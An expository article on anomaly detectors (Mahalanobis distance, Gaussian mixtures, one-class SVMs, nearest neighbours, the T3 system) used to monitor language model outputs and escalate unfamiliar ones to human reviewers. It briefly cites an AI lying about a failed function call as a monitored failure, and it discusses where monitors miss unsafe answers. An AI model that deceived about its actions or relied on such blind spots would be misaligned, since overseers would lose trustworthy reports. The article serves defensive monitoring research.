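# One-class and density-based anomaly detectors for flagging and abstaining on AI model outputs

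## What it means to score a model's output and abstain

An anomaly detector is a statistical procedure that learns what a collection of examples looks like and then scores each new example, with higher scores for those that resemble the collection less. When developers use one to monitor a language model, the examples are the model's *outputs*, meaning the texts it writes and the actions it takes. The collection is a *reference set* of outputs that someone has judged safe (or, in some designs, unsafe). Outputs that look familiar go through to the user. For the others, the system can *abstain* from giving an automatic verdict of safe or unsafe and *escalate* the output to a human reviewer.

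The idea comes from engineers who monitored helicopter gearboxes, electric motors and nuclear plants. They had many readings from normal operation but very few from breakdowns, so they modelled the normal readings and treated any departure from them as a warning. The term "one-class classification", which means learning from a single kind of example, dates from 1996.

### From text to action

Suppose someone asks a household-advice assistant how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth, and the assistant tells them to soak it in equal parts bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. A detector needs numbers to measure distances between texts, so the system first turns the answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. The numbers can come from a sentence encoder, a neural network that places texts of similar meaning close together, or from the internal activations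 of a language model. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses both kinds. Its smallest encoder gives 384 numbers per text, and the larger of its two language models gives 2,048.

The detector computes a score from the embedding. Depending on the method, the score reflects how far the new point lies from the centre of the reference set, how sparse the reference examples are around that point, or which side of a boundary the point falls on. The bleach answer is a short, polite cleaning tip, and its embedding probably lies among those of many other cleaning tips, so its score is low.

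Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. A common way to choose one is to run the detector on safe examples not used to fit it and find the value that only a small share of their scores exceed. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, write S(x) for the score of a conversation x and choose the threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 over safe conversations of a familiar kind, which means that 1% of those conversations are flagged.

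The last step is to act on the score. Feng and colleagues mention blocking the response and reporting the conversation to the developer for review. A single threshold yields only two outcomes, so a system that passes some outputs, blocks others and escalates the rest needs a second threshold or a second detector. With one detector for safe examples and one for unsafe examples, four verdicts are possible, including rejection by both. The bleach answer passes even when every part of the pipeline works correctly, because it does look like a cleaning tip.

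### Measuring a detector

Take ten outputs, five safe and five unsafe, and suppose a detector gives them the scores 1 to 10, with high scores more suspect.

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |

If the developer flags everything that scores 6 or more, the detector catches four of the five unsafe outputs. Its *recall*, the share of unsafe outputs it flags, is 80%. It also flags the safe output that scored 8, so its *false positive rate*, the share of safe outputs it flags, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 9 eliminates false positives but lowers recall to 40%.

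Changing the threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other, so researchers usually fix one and report the other. Feng and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. In the toy set, recall is 80% at a false positive rate of 20%. FPR@95 instead fixes recall, measuring the share of safe items flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unsafe ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats FPR@95 as the critical figure for safety uses because it shows how much the detector would inconvenience ordinary users while catching nearly all unsafe outputs. The toy set has only five unsafe outputs, so catching 95% means catching all five, which gives an FPR@95 of 40%.

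AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) state in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The toy set has 25 pairs of one unsafe and one safe output. The unsafe outputs at 10 and 9 score higher than all five safe ones, those at 7 and 6 score higher than four each, and the one at 4 scores higher than three. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Reversing the scores would give 0.16, and the ranking would still be informative but inverted.

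A score with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at a given threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers, one of Kadadekar's scores had an AUROC of 0.738, but a threshold that let through about 5% of the unsafe responses let through only 26% of the safe ones.

The toy set also makes the detector look more useful than it would be if unsafe outputs were rare, because half of the set is unsafe. If only ten of 10,000 outputs were unsafe, a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would flag eight unsafe outputs and 1,998 safe ones. Even with a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about a hundred safe ones. AUROC doesn't change with how rare the unsafe items are, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel consider it less than ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Plain accuracy is worse, since a system that flagged nothing would be right on 99.9% of these outputs.

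Even on balanced data, accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general-purpose language models moderate the same items from seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

### Which text the score is about

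"Yes, equal parts is fine" is a harmless answer about mixing oil and vinegar but a dangerous one about mixing bleach and vinegar. A detector that receives only the response cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to give it the prompt too. But a detector given both can reach a good AUROC from the prompt alone. Kadadekar scored prompts without their responses and still reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.73 on the dataset BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, because people who ask about dangerous things get unsafe answers more often. When he kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, the AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Relying on the prompt is a problem because a model can respond safely to an unsafe request by refusing it.

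*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates the text being judged from the context that helps to interpret it, so moderating the prompt and moderating the response become different choices of target within one sequence. Benchmarks are less consistent about the target. Among the seven that Hu combined, the target is a prompt and response pair in BeaverTails, a user's prompt in XSTest, and a free-standing statement about a group of people in ToxiGen. A detector's results on one benchmark may not carry over to another because the targets differ.

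The detector can also use the model's *hidden states*, the vectors a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes one such system, OutGuard, which applies a classifier to hidden states from selected layers and compares its score with a threshold. A *high* score means safe in OutGuard, but conventions differ between systems, so readers need to check the direction before comparing scores.

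Hidden states are available while the model is still writing, so the developer must also decide when to score. A check on the finished response can use the whole text but, as *PGuard* (2026) points out, finds unsafe content only after the model has generated it. Checking every token brings the least delay, but *SentGuard* (2026) notes that this requires one call to the guard per token and often means judging a fragment, such as "Soak it in equal parts bleach and", that is not yet dangerous. *SentGuard* therefore checks whole sentences. The guard examines one sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have already passed. Ganguly and colleagues instead ran their detector at fixed intervals, as short as every 20 tokens, and measured less than 6% overhead.

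### Learning from one class or from two

The usual tool is a *guard model*, a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text to classify prompts or outputs as one or the other. A *one-class detector* learns from examples of only one kind and estimates the range of examples that belong to that kind. Because a guard model learns only a boundary between safe and unsafe, it assigns text that resembles neither kind to one side or the other, possibly with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can only tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the features that separate cars from trucks happen to match some features of the dog.

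The most obvious practical reason to do without unsafe examples is that they are scarce. Qwen (2025) trained its guard model, Qwen3Guard, on more than 1.19 million safe and unsafe samples. Models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team had to generate the unsafe responses with base models, which have not had that training. Kadadekar notes that unsafe examples can also be sensitive and expensive to curate.

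The remaining difficulty is that the collection is never complete, however much labelling is done. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, note that a fixed set of unsafe examples leaves out new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), harmful behaviours that nobody has labelled, and subject areas new to the model. Ganguly and colleagues see this as a lasting advantage for attackers, who need only one new form of prompt, while defenders have to keep adding to a catalogue.

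When good labels are available, however, ignoring them makes detection worse. Chen and colleagues compared one-class detectors on hidden states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on both classes. On Llama 3 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 and the best one-class detector reached 0.937. On the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, the probe reached 0.982, but the better of their own two one-class methods reached only 0.794. A one-class detector's performance seems to depend heavily on the quality of the representation it uses.

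### Unusual, harmful or wrong

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, when it is unlike the reference data, so the term's meaning depends on which data they use. Feng and colleagues deliberately left several kinds of failure, such as lying about a failed function call, out of their monitors' training set, then tested the monitors on those failures. The test conversations are OOD relative to that training set, but the researchers acknowledge that not all of them are OOD relative to the text on which the underlying language models were first trained.

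Their experiment with Swahili shows how much the flagging rate depends on the reference set. They machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through a guard model combined with an OOD detector. The combination flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, the share flagged dropped to 7.6%.

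Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection, which concerns points from a different distribution, from anomaly detection, which can also pick out rare but genuine members of the original distribution. A safe answer about an obscure medieval dye might be one of these rare members, and its score alone would not be enough to tell whether the traffic had changed.

Whether an output is *unusual* depends on the reference set it is compared with, while whether it is *harmful* depends on its consequences, or on a policy that tries to anticipate them. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) makes this distinction. Its detector is a language model fine-tuned on the simulated activity logs of benign employees, and its score is the average of −log p over the tokens in a day's log, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A high score means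 that the model predicted the log badly, which does not by definition mean malicious intent.

Whether an output is *wrong* is separate from whether it is unusual or harmful. The bleach answer is wrong and harmful but not unusual, and the correct advice in Swahili is unusual but harmless. An ordinary-looking answer with the wrong date for a battle hurts nobody, while accurate instructions for making a poison are harmful because they are right.

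"Wrong" can also describe the safety verdict instead of the answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied classifiers in general and separated the task of predicting whether a classifier has made a mistake from that of detecting whether its input comes from a different distribution. For both tasks they used the probability that the classifier gives to its preferred label, which often worked. That probability is still a poor guide on its own. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its preferred label an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise.

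The distinction affects which outputs reach a human reviewer. Hu defines abstaining as routing an item to a human reviewer, and picks the items on which the moderating model has least confidence. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a separate model to estimate the probability that the moderator's verdict is correct, and escalate when the estimate falls below a threshold chosen to balance the burden of review against the harm of a missed error. Both methods are meant to catch mistaken verdicts, while a detector with a reference set is meant to catch unfamiliar outputs, so they can flag different items. For example, a guard model may have low confidence in its verdict on a borderline joke of a type common in its training data, in which case a rule based on confidence would send the joke to a reviewer and a rule based on familiarity would not. The model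 may also give a confident verdict on an output unlike anything in its training data, which only the familiarity rule would send.

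## How one-class SVMs, Gaussian models and mixtures produce a score

A rule based on familiarity needs a number for how well an output fits a reference set. The embeddings of the reference set are dense in some regions and sparse in others, and a new output is suspect if its embedding falls in a sparse region. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) formalizes this with the *density level set*. If p is the probability density that generated the reference examples, the level set for a chosen α is the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the probability. With α = 0.01 and a reference set of safe outputs, the region holds 99% of safe outputs of the same kind, and the detector flags everything outside it.

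Gaussian models and mixtures estimate the density p and then apply a threshold to it, while one-class SVMs estimate only the boundary. Estimating p takes more data because it amounts to finding the level sets for every α at once, but it also makes it possible to rank every point by how typical it is. The boundary methods follow the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, when data are limited, one should avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step.

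### One Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Fitting it means computing the mean μ of the reference embeddings and their covariance matrix V, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The score of a new point x is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

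D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix V gives less weight to deviations in directions where the reference set varies a lot and more weight to those where it varies little. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is −½D² plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so ranking points from largest to smallest distance also ranks them from lowest to highest density under the fitted Gaussian.

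Suppose each safe answer from a household-advice assistant is reduced to two uncorrelated numbers, both with mean 0 and with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 9/4 = 2.25 for (3, 0) and 9/0.25 = 36 for (0, 3), giving distances of 1.5 and 6. Under a two-dimensional Gaussian model, the probability that D² exceeds t is e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.21 flags about 1% of safe answers. With this threshold, the detector flags (0, 3) and passes (3, 0).

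With real embeddings, the covariance matrix V may have no inverse. A set of n examples varies in at most n − 1 directions around its mean, so if the embedding has n or more dimensions, the reference set has zero variance in some directions. The slightest deviation in one of those directions would count as infinitely far. For example, *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested ten general-purpose anomaly detectors on text embeddings. One of its datasets has 3,000 training messages, and several of its embedding models produce 4,096 numbers per text, which leaves at least 1,097 directions with zero variance.

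The usual remedy is to regularise V by adding a small constant λ to every variance on its diagonal. If the reference set has no variance in some direction and a new output deviates by 0.5 in it, that deviation adds 0.25/λ to D², which is 25 when λ = 0.01 and 0.25 when λ = 1. The choice of λ alone can therefore determine whether an output is flagged. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of plain Euclidean distance, and the detector loses its advantage in the worked example.

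Having more examples than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian to 1,000 safe embeddings of 384 numbers each, and the embeddings really do follow a Gaussian. D² averages almost exactly 384 on those examples but about 625 on new safe outputs from the same distribution, because the fit underestimates the variance in some directions. The textbook 99% cutoff for 384 dimensions is about 451, which would flag nearly every new safe output. Setting the threshold from safe examples held out of the fit avoids this, since their scores are inflated in the same way.

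### Gaussian mixtures

Even a well-estimated Gaussian describes only one ellipsoidal cloud. Suppose the assistant answers questions about cleaning and cooking, and along one direction the answers form two equal groups, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all the answers has mean 0 and variance 26. It assigns its highest density to 0, where there are hardly any reference examples.

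A Gaussian mixture model handles this by adding several Gaussians together:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Vₖ)

N is the Gaussian density, and the weights πₖ sum to one. The usual anomaly score is −log p(x). With one component on each group, the score is 13.4 at 0 and 1.6 at 5, so the empty middle now gets the higher score, as it should. Engineers have used mixtures this way to represent a machine's typical states, with one component for each state.

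The fitting procedure is *expectation-maximisation*, which starts from a guess at the components and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that each component produced each example. In the case above, an example at 0.1 would belong 73% to the component at 5 and 27% to the one at −5. The maximisation step then re-estimates each component's weight, mean and covariance, weighting every example by those probabilities. No round can lower the likelihood of the reference data, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution if the starting guess is bad, so practitioners run it from several starts. It can also fail when one component centres on a single example and its variance shrinks towards zero, because the likelihood then grows without limit while the model learns nothing useful. Setting a minimum variance prevents this.

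The developer must also choose the number of components. More components always fit the reference set at least as well, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes extra parameters. It equals −2 log L + m log n, where L is the likelihood of the reference data, m the number of fitted parameters and n the number of examples. The developer fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

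The number of components selected by BIC depends heavily on the form of the covariance matrix. A *full* matrix includes the covariance of every pair of coordinates, which in 384 dimensions means 74,304 parameters per component, including the mean. A *diagonal* matrix keeps only the variances, which reduces the total to 768. With 1,000 examples, adding a full component improves BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 257 per example, compared with less than 3 for a diagonal component. In practice, the choice is often between one or two full components and many diagonal ones.

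With a diagonal covariance, each component ignores correlations. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together in safe answers. The point (1, −1) breaks this pattern and (1, 1) follows it. With a full covariance, their squared distances are 20 and 1.05. With a diagonal one, both are 2, and neither point looks unusual. Several diagonal components placed along the correlated direction can recover some of the pattern, but this means fitting more components.

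BIC measures how well the mixture fits the reference set, with a penalty for extra parameters, and a mixture with a good BIC may still separate safe from unsafe outputs poorly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* attributes the popularity of kernel density estimation partly to the practical difficulty of fitting mixtures and choosing their parameters. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of density on every reference example and adds the bumps up. Any density model can also assign high likelihood to unfamiliar data.

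### Drawing a boundary: SVDD and the one-class SVM

*Support vector data description* (SVDD), from Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, encloses the reference set in the smallest sphere that will hold most of it. The fit chooses a centre c, a radius R and a slack ξᵢ for each example so as to minimise

R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack is the amount by which an example may fall outside the sphere. Without it, one stray example could make the sphere much larger. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty on slack. A small ν means a heavy penalty and a large sphere. A new point's score is ‖x − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere.

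A sphere around raw embeddings is a crude shape, so SVDD usually works in a transformed space. A function φ maps each embedding to a space of many more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to a curved or even disconnected boundary around the original points. SVDD doesn't have to compute φ itself, only a *kernel* k(x, y), which is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) and measures their similarity. Software solves a reformulated problem, set out by Chang, Lee and Lin, with one weight αᵢ per example. The weights sum to one, and none may exceed a cap C, which equals 1/(νn) in the notation above. The centre of the sphere is the weighted average of the mapped examples. Most weights are usually zero, and the examples with positive weights are the *support vectors*.

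The one-class SVM uses a flat boundary where SVDD uses a sphere. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, adapted the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, to data without labels. Their method treats the origin of the transformed space as if it were the other class and looks for a plane that separates the reference examples from it by as much as possible. The fit minimises

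½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where w gives the direction of the plane and ρ its offset. The solution again depends only on weighted support vectors, and the anomaly score is

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The sum is a weighted average of the new output's similarity to each support vector. When the sum is below ρ, the score is positive and the output lies outside the boundary.

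The usual kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, SVDD and the one-class SVM give the same answer. Every point has similarity 1 with itself, so all the mapped points lie on one sphere around the origin, and a ball and a plane both cut a round cap from that sphere. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) credits Schölkopf's team with proving that the solutions coincide for every kernel that depends only on x − y, with ν = 1/(nC). They can differ with other kernels, such as the plain inner product on embeddings of varying length.

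The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of training examples that fall outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors, meaning examples with positive weight. Both bounds follow from the weights, which sum to one and are each at most 1/(νn). Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most νn examples can be outside. At least νn examples must have positive weight, because fewer could not bring the sum to one. With 1,000 safe answers and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 0.02, so at most 50 answers lie outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors.

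ν bounds the share of outliers among the examples used in the fit, not the false positive rate on new outputs. In a technical report of the same title, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues originally sought a region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with a probability bounded by ν. The shares of outliers and support vectors converge to ν as the reference set grows, but only if the data come from a distribution with no repeated values. With a finite set, the share of support vectors gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate, and scoring held-out safe outputs gives a better one.

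The kernel width, set by γ, matters at least as much. Suppose two safe answers have a squared distance of 1. With γ = 1, their similarity is 0.37. With γ = 100, it is practically zero, which isolates each reference answer. Nearly all of them become support vectors, and the detector rejects new safe answers that don't almost duplicate an old one. With γ = 0.00001, the similarity is 0.99999, the score reduces to the distance from a weighted mean, and the boundary is close to a sphere.

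*NovelCraft* (2022) introduced an image dataset for detecting novelty and fitted an RBF one-class SVM to neural features with 4,096 dimensions, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers tried nine values of ν and nine of γ, from 0.00001 to 1, and kept the pair with the best AUROC on validation data. The best pair was ν = 0.8 and γ = 0.00001, the smallest γ tried. With that γ, no two images could have a similarity below about 0.96, so the kernel barely distinguished nearby images from distant ones. The high ν allowed up to 80% of the normal training images to fall outside the boundary, which makes the built-in threshold useless even if the ranking is good. On a variant of the dataset, the best γ was nearly 180 times larger. Computing a validation AUROC also requires both normal and anomalous examples, so a one-class detector tuned this way has used some anomalies.

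The RBF score also has a ceiling, ρ. Once a point is far from every support vector, the sum is close to zero and the score is close to ρ, so a slightly strange output and a very strange one may get nearly equal scores. Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as a point moves farther from the mean. The ceiling hardly matters for a yes-or-no decision, but it does matter if reviewers should see the strangest outputs first.

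SVDD, the one-class SVM and kernel density estimation also implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space. Unsafe answers that cluster close to safe ones, such as a bleach recipe among cleaning tips, violate this assumption. Tax and Duin's SVDD can use known bad examples to tighten its sphere, which improves the boundary but means the method is no longer one-class.

### Nearest neighbours and Deep SVDD

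The k-nearest-neighbour score requires no fitting. The system stores the reference embeddings and scores a new output by its distance to the k-th closest one. Xiao and Fan used k = 3. A single unsafe answer mislabelled as safe would give nearby outputs low anomaly scores if k were 1, whereas k = 3 would require three such answers close together. However, a larger k also makes a small but legitimate topic look anomalous if it has fewer than k examples. The score works for clusters of any shape but doesn't adjust for local density, so a safe answer in a sparse region can score higher than an odd one at the edge of a tight cluster. Some detectors compute several nearest-neighbour measures and feed them to a mixture or a one-class SVM.

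Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network trained to map the reference examples close to a centre. The score is the squared distance to that centre in the network's output space. Designers have to restrict the network to prevent collapse, in which it maps every input to the centre, achieving a perfect training loss but detecting no anomalies.

Deep detectors seem to add little when the embeddings are already good. Xiao and Fan tested seven classical detectors and three deep ones, including Deep SVDD, with 33 embeddings of each dataset. On embeddings from large language models, the deep methods had no advantage over nearest neighbours or the one-class SVM. The anomalies included spam, negative film reviews and classified ads in newsgroups, so the result is better evidence about text in general than about unsafe model outputs.

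The embedding made much more difference. On the spam dataset, the ten detectors had an average AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance, with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. With a version of LLaMA-2 tuned to produce embeddings, the average was 0.91. That result used only the final token's vector to represent each message, and averaging the vectors of all the tokens instead lowered it to 0.79. On the IMDB film reviews, where negative reviews counted as the anomalies, no embedding averaged above 0.57.

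### What many dimensions do to the scores

Distances between random points become more similar, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions are 1.8 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 384 dimensions the average is 27.7 and the standard deviation is still only 1.0, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. A nearest-neighbour score then carries little information, because the closest reference example is barely closer than a typical one.

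An RBF kernel with γ = 1 would give nearly zero similarity for every pair of points in that 384-dimensional cloud, where the average squared distance is 768. A common default sets γ to one divided by the product of the number of dimensions and the variance of the data, which keeps the similarity of a typical pair near 0.14. For a Gaussian, the number of distinct covariance entries grows with the square of the dimension, reaching about 8.4 million at 4,096 dimensions, and a mixture with full covariances multiplies that by the number of components. Kernel density estimation scales worst, because the sample size it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

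Real embeddings are easier to model than these figures suggest, because their coordinates are correlated and much of the variation may lie in far fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions. Developers often reduce embeddings before fitting, typically with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. A Gaussian in 50 dimensions has 1,275 distinct covariance entries, which a few thousand examples can estimate reasonably well.

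Reduction can also remove the information needed to detect anomalies. In the worked example, PCA with one component would keep the first coordinate, whose variance is 4, and drop the second. The point (0, 3), which was the only one flagged, would then land on the mean and get the most normal score possible. One remedy is to score each point by how badly the kept directions reconstruct it, as the PCA detector in *Text-ADBench* does. This error is 3 for (0, 3) and 0 for (3, 0).

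Coordinates with the largest numbers dominate Euclidean distances, and the RBF kernels built on them, whether or not those coordinates are meaningful. Normalisation prevents this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference set. In the worked example, the two points become (1.5, 0) and (0, 6), and their Euclidean distances equal their Mahalanobis distances. The two distances would differ if the coordinates were correlated, because the division corrects only for spread. An unregularised Mahalanobis distance does not need this rescaling, but adding λ makes the units matter again, because a λ that is negligible next to a variance of 100 can overwhelm one of 0.001.

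Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes differences in magnitude, so distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. This helps if magnitude mostly reflects something irrelevant, such as text length, and hurts if unsafe outputs differ from safe ones in magnitude. The developer has to compute any means, scales and PCA directions from the reference set and keep them fixed when new outputs arrive. Recomputing them on a batch that contains many strange outputs would make those outputs look more normal.

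### Why raw scores do not add up

The sum of several detectors' scores has no stable meaning, because many estimators target some increasing transformation of the density, which preserves only the order of the points. Squaring a Mahalanobis distance, for instance, leaves its ranking unchanged but can reverse the ranking of a sum that includes it. If output A has a Mahalanobis distance of 2 and a nearest-neighbour distance of 3, while output B has 3.5 and 1, the sums are 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so A looks more suspect. If the Mahalanobis distance is squared first, the sums are 7 for A and 13.25 for B, so B looks more suspect.

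Comparing scores can mislead even when the same estimator is fitted to both reference sets. Suppose that, in one dimension, safe outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unsafe outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. An output at 2 is 2 standard deviations from the safe mean and only 0.2 from the unsafe mean, so by Mahalanobis distance it fits the unsafe set better. Yet its density is higher under the safe Gaussian (0.054) than under the unsafe one (0.039), because the density includes a normalising factor that shrinks as the standard deviation grows, and Mahalanobis distance omits it.

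A safer method is to convert each score into a tail share, the fraction of held-out examples from the detector's own reference set that score at least as high. If 3 of 1,000 held-out safe answers score at least as high as a new answer, its tail share is 0.003. Tail shares from different detectors are on a common scale, so a developer can average them or flag an output when any one of them is very small. The second rule flags more safe outputs than each detector would alone, so the combined system needs its own threshold. Tail shares also can't distinguish between outputs that score higher than every held-out example, because they all get a share of zero.

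## The case for modelling only safe text

A developer can fit any of these detectors to safe examples, unsafe examples or both. Some researchers argue that safe examples are enough. Nobody can list every harmful request or answer in advance, but acceptable use is easy to sample, so they think a monitor should learn what acceptable use looks like and treat everything else as suspect. Ganguly and colleagues presented the fullest version of this idea, a system called T3, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their poster phrased the idea as the question "Does this still look like typical safe usage?"

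The argument assumes that safe prompts are concentrated in a recognisable region of the embedding space and that harmful prompts fall outside it. The detector will flag too many safe prompts if the first assumption is wrong, and miss harmful ones if the second is. A developer can check the first assumption using safe prompts alone, but needs harmful examples to check the second. Ganguly and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that an attack has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for jailbreaks built from role-play or encoded text, but less so for harmful requests in plain words. It also doesn't apply to the bleach answer, which involves no attack.

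### Typical is not the same as probable

The word "typical" comes from information theory. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails. All heads still comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because it is a single sequence, while about 17 trillion sequences have exactly 90 heads. The *typical set* contains the sequences for which −(1/n) log p, the average surprise per flip, is close to the coin's entropy. It includes nearly every long sequence the coin produces but excludes the all-heads sequence.

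If embeddings follow a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, their density is highest at the mean. But 90% of them lie in a thin shell, at a distance of 30.8 to 33.2 from the mean. A detector that uses density or Mahalanobis distance gives a point at the mean the most normal score possible, even though embeddings almost never fall there.

*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of T3, works on images and shows how badly density can mislead. One comparison tested whether generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could pick out pictures of house numbers. When low likelihood counted as suspect, the AUROC was 0.065, which means the house numbers nearly always got a higher likelihood than the photographs. Testing whether the likelihood was typical raised the AUROC to 0.87, and Forte itself reached at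 least 0.98.

Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for AI assistants, and found that the embeddings lay in a shell around their mean, as expected. High-dimensional data often do this, so the shell is weak evidence that harmful prompts lie elsewhere. They also compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, and Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUROC of 0.944. But the same distance did worse on their full set of toxicity benchmarks, where it scored between 0.62 and 0.73, and on harmful requests, where it scored between 0.22 and 0.54.

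### How T3 measures typicality

T3 embeds each text with three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales every embedding to length 1. It then describes the neighbourhood of each new text with four features taken from Forte.

Suppose there are m reference texts x₁ to xₘ and a test batch of n new texts. Let B(xᵢ) be the smallest ball around xᵢ that contains its k nearest neighbours among the other reference texts. For a new text y, let B(y) be the smallest ball around y that contains its k nearest neighbours among the *other new texts*. The features are:

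- Precision(y) = 1 if y lies inside at least one B(xᵢ), and 0 otherwise
- Density(y) = (1/km) × the number of balls B(xᵢ) that contain y
- Recall(y) = (1/m) × the number of reference texts inside B(y)
- Coverage(y) = 1 if B(y) contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise

The names come from research on judging image generators. "Recall" here is unrelated to the recall of a detector.

A one-dimensional example with k = 1 shows how the four measures work. The reference texts are at 0, 1 and 3, and the new texts are at 1.4, 2.2, 9 and 9.5. The text at 1.4 lies inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. The nearest other new text is 0.8 away, and the ball of that radius around 1.4 contains only the reference text at 1, so the recall is 1/3 and the coverage is 1. The text at 9 scores 0 on all four.

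Ganguly and colleagues prove that when the new texts come from the same distribution as the reference set, the expected values are k/n for recall, 1/m for density, and at most 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ for coverage, while expected precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. The recall result follows from symmetry. A reference text falls inside B(y) if it is among the k closest to y in a group of n texts, made up of itself and the n − 1 new texts other than y. All n come from the same distribution, so each has the same probability, k/n, of being among the k closest.

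If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, the expected precision tends to 1 − α instead of 1. If harmful and safe prompts occupy the same region in different proportions, the expected coverage is lower than when their distributions match. The limiting formula for coverage, 1 − e^(−λk) with λ = m/n, seems to be wrong, since it gives 0.63 for k = 1 and sets of equal size, when by symmetry the value should be about one half. The conclusion that coverage is highest when the distributions match still holds. All these results concern averages over large samples, so they apply more to detecting that a batch has changed than to sorting individual prompts.

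With three encoders, each text has 12 features. To learn the normal values of these features, T3 splits the safe reference set in half and treats one half as the new texts. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the 12 features, whereas an ordinary detector would fit the embeddings themselves. For the mixture, T3 uses BIC to choose the number of components, up to 64.

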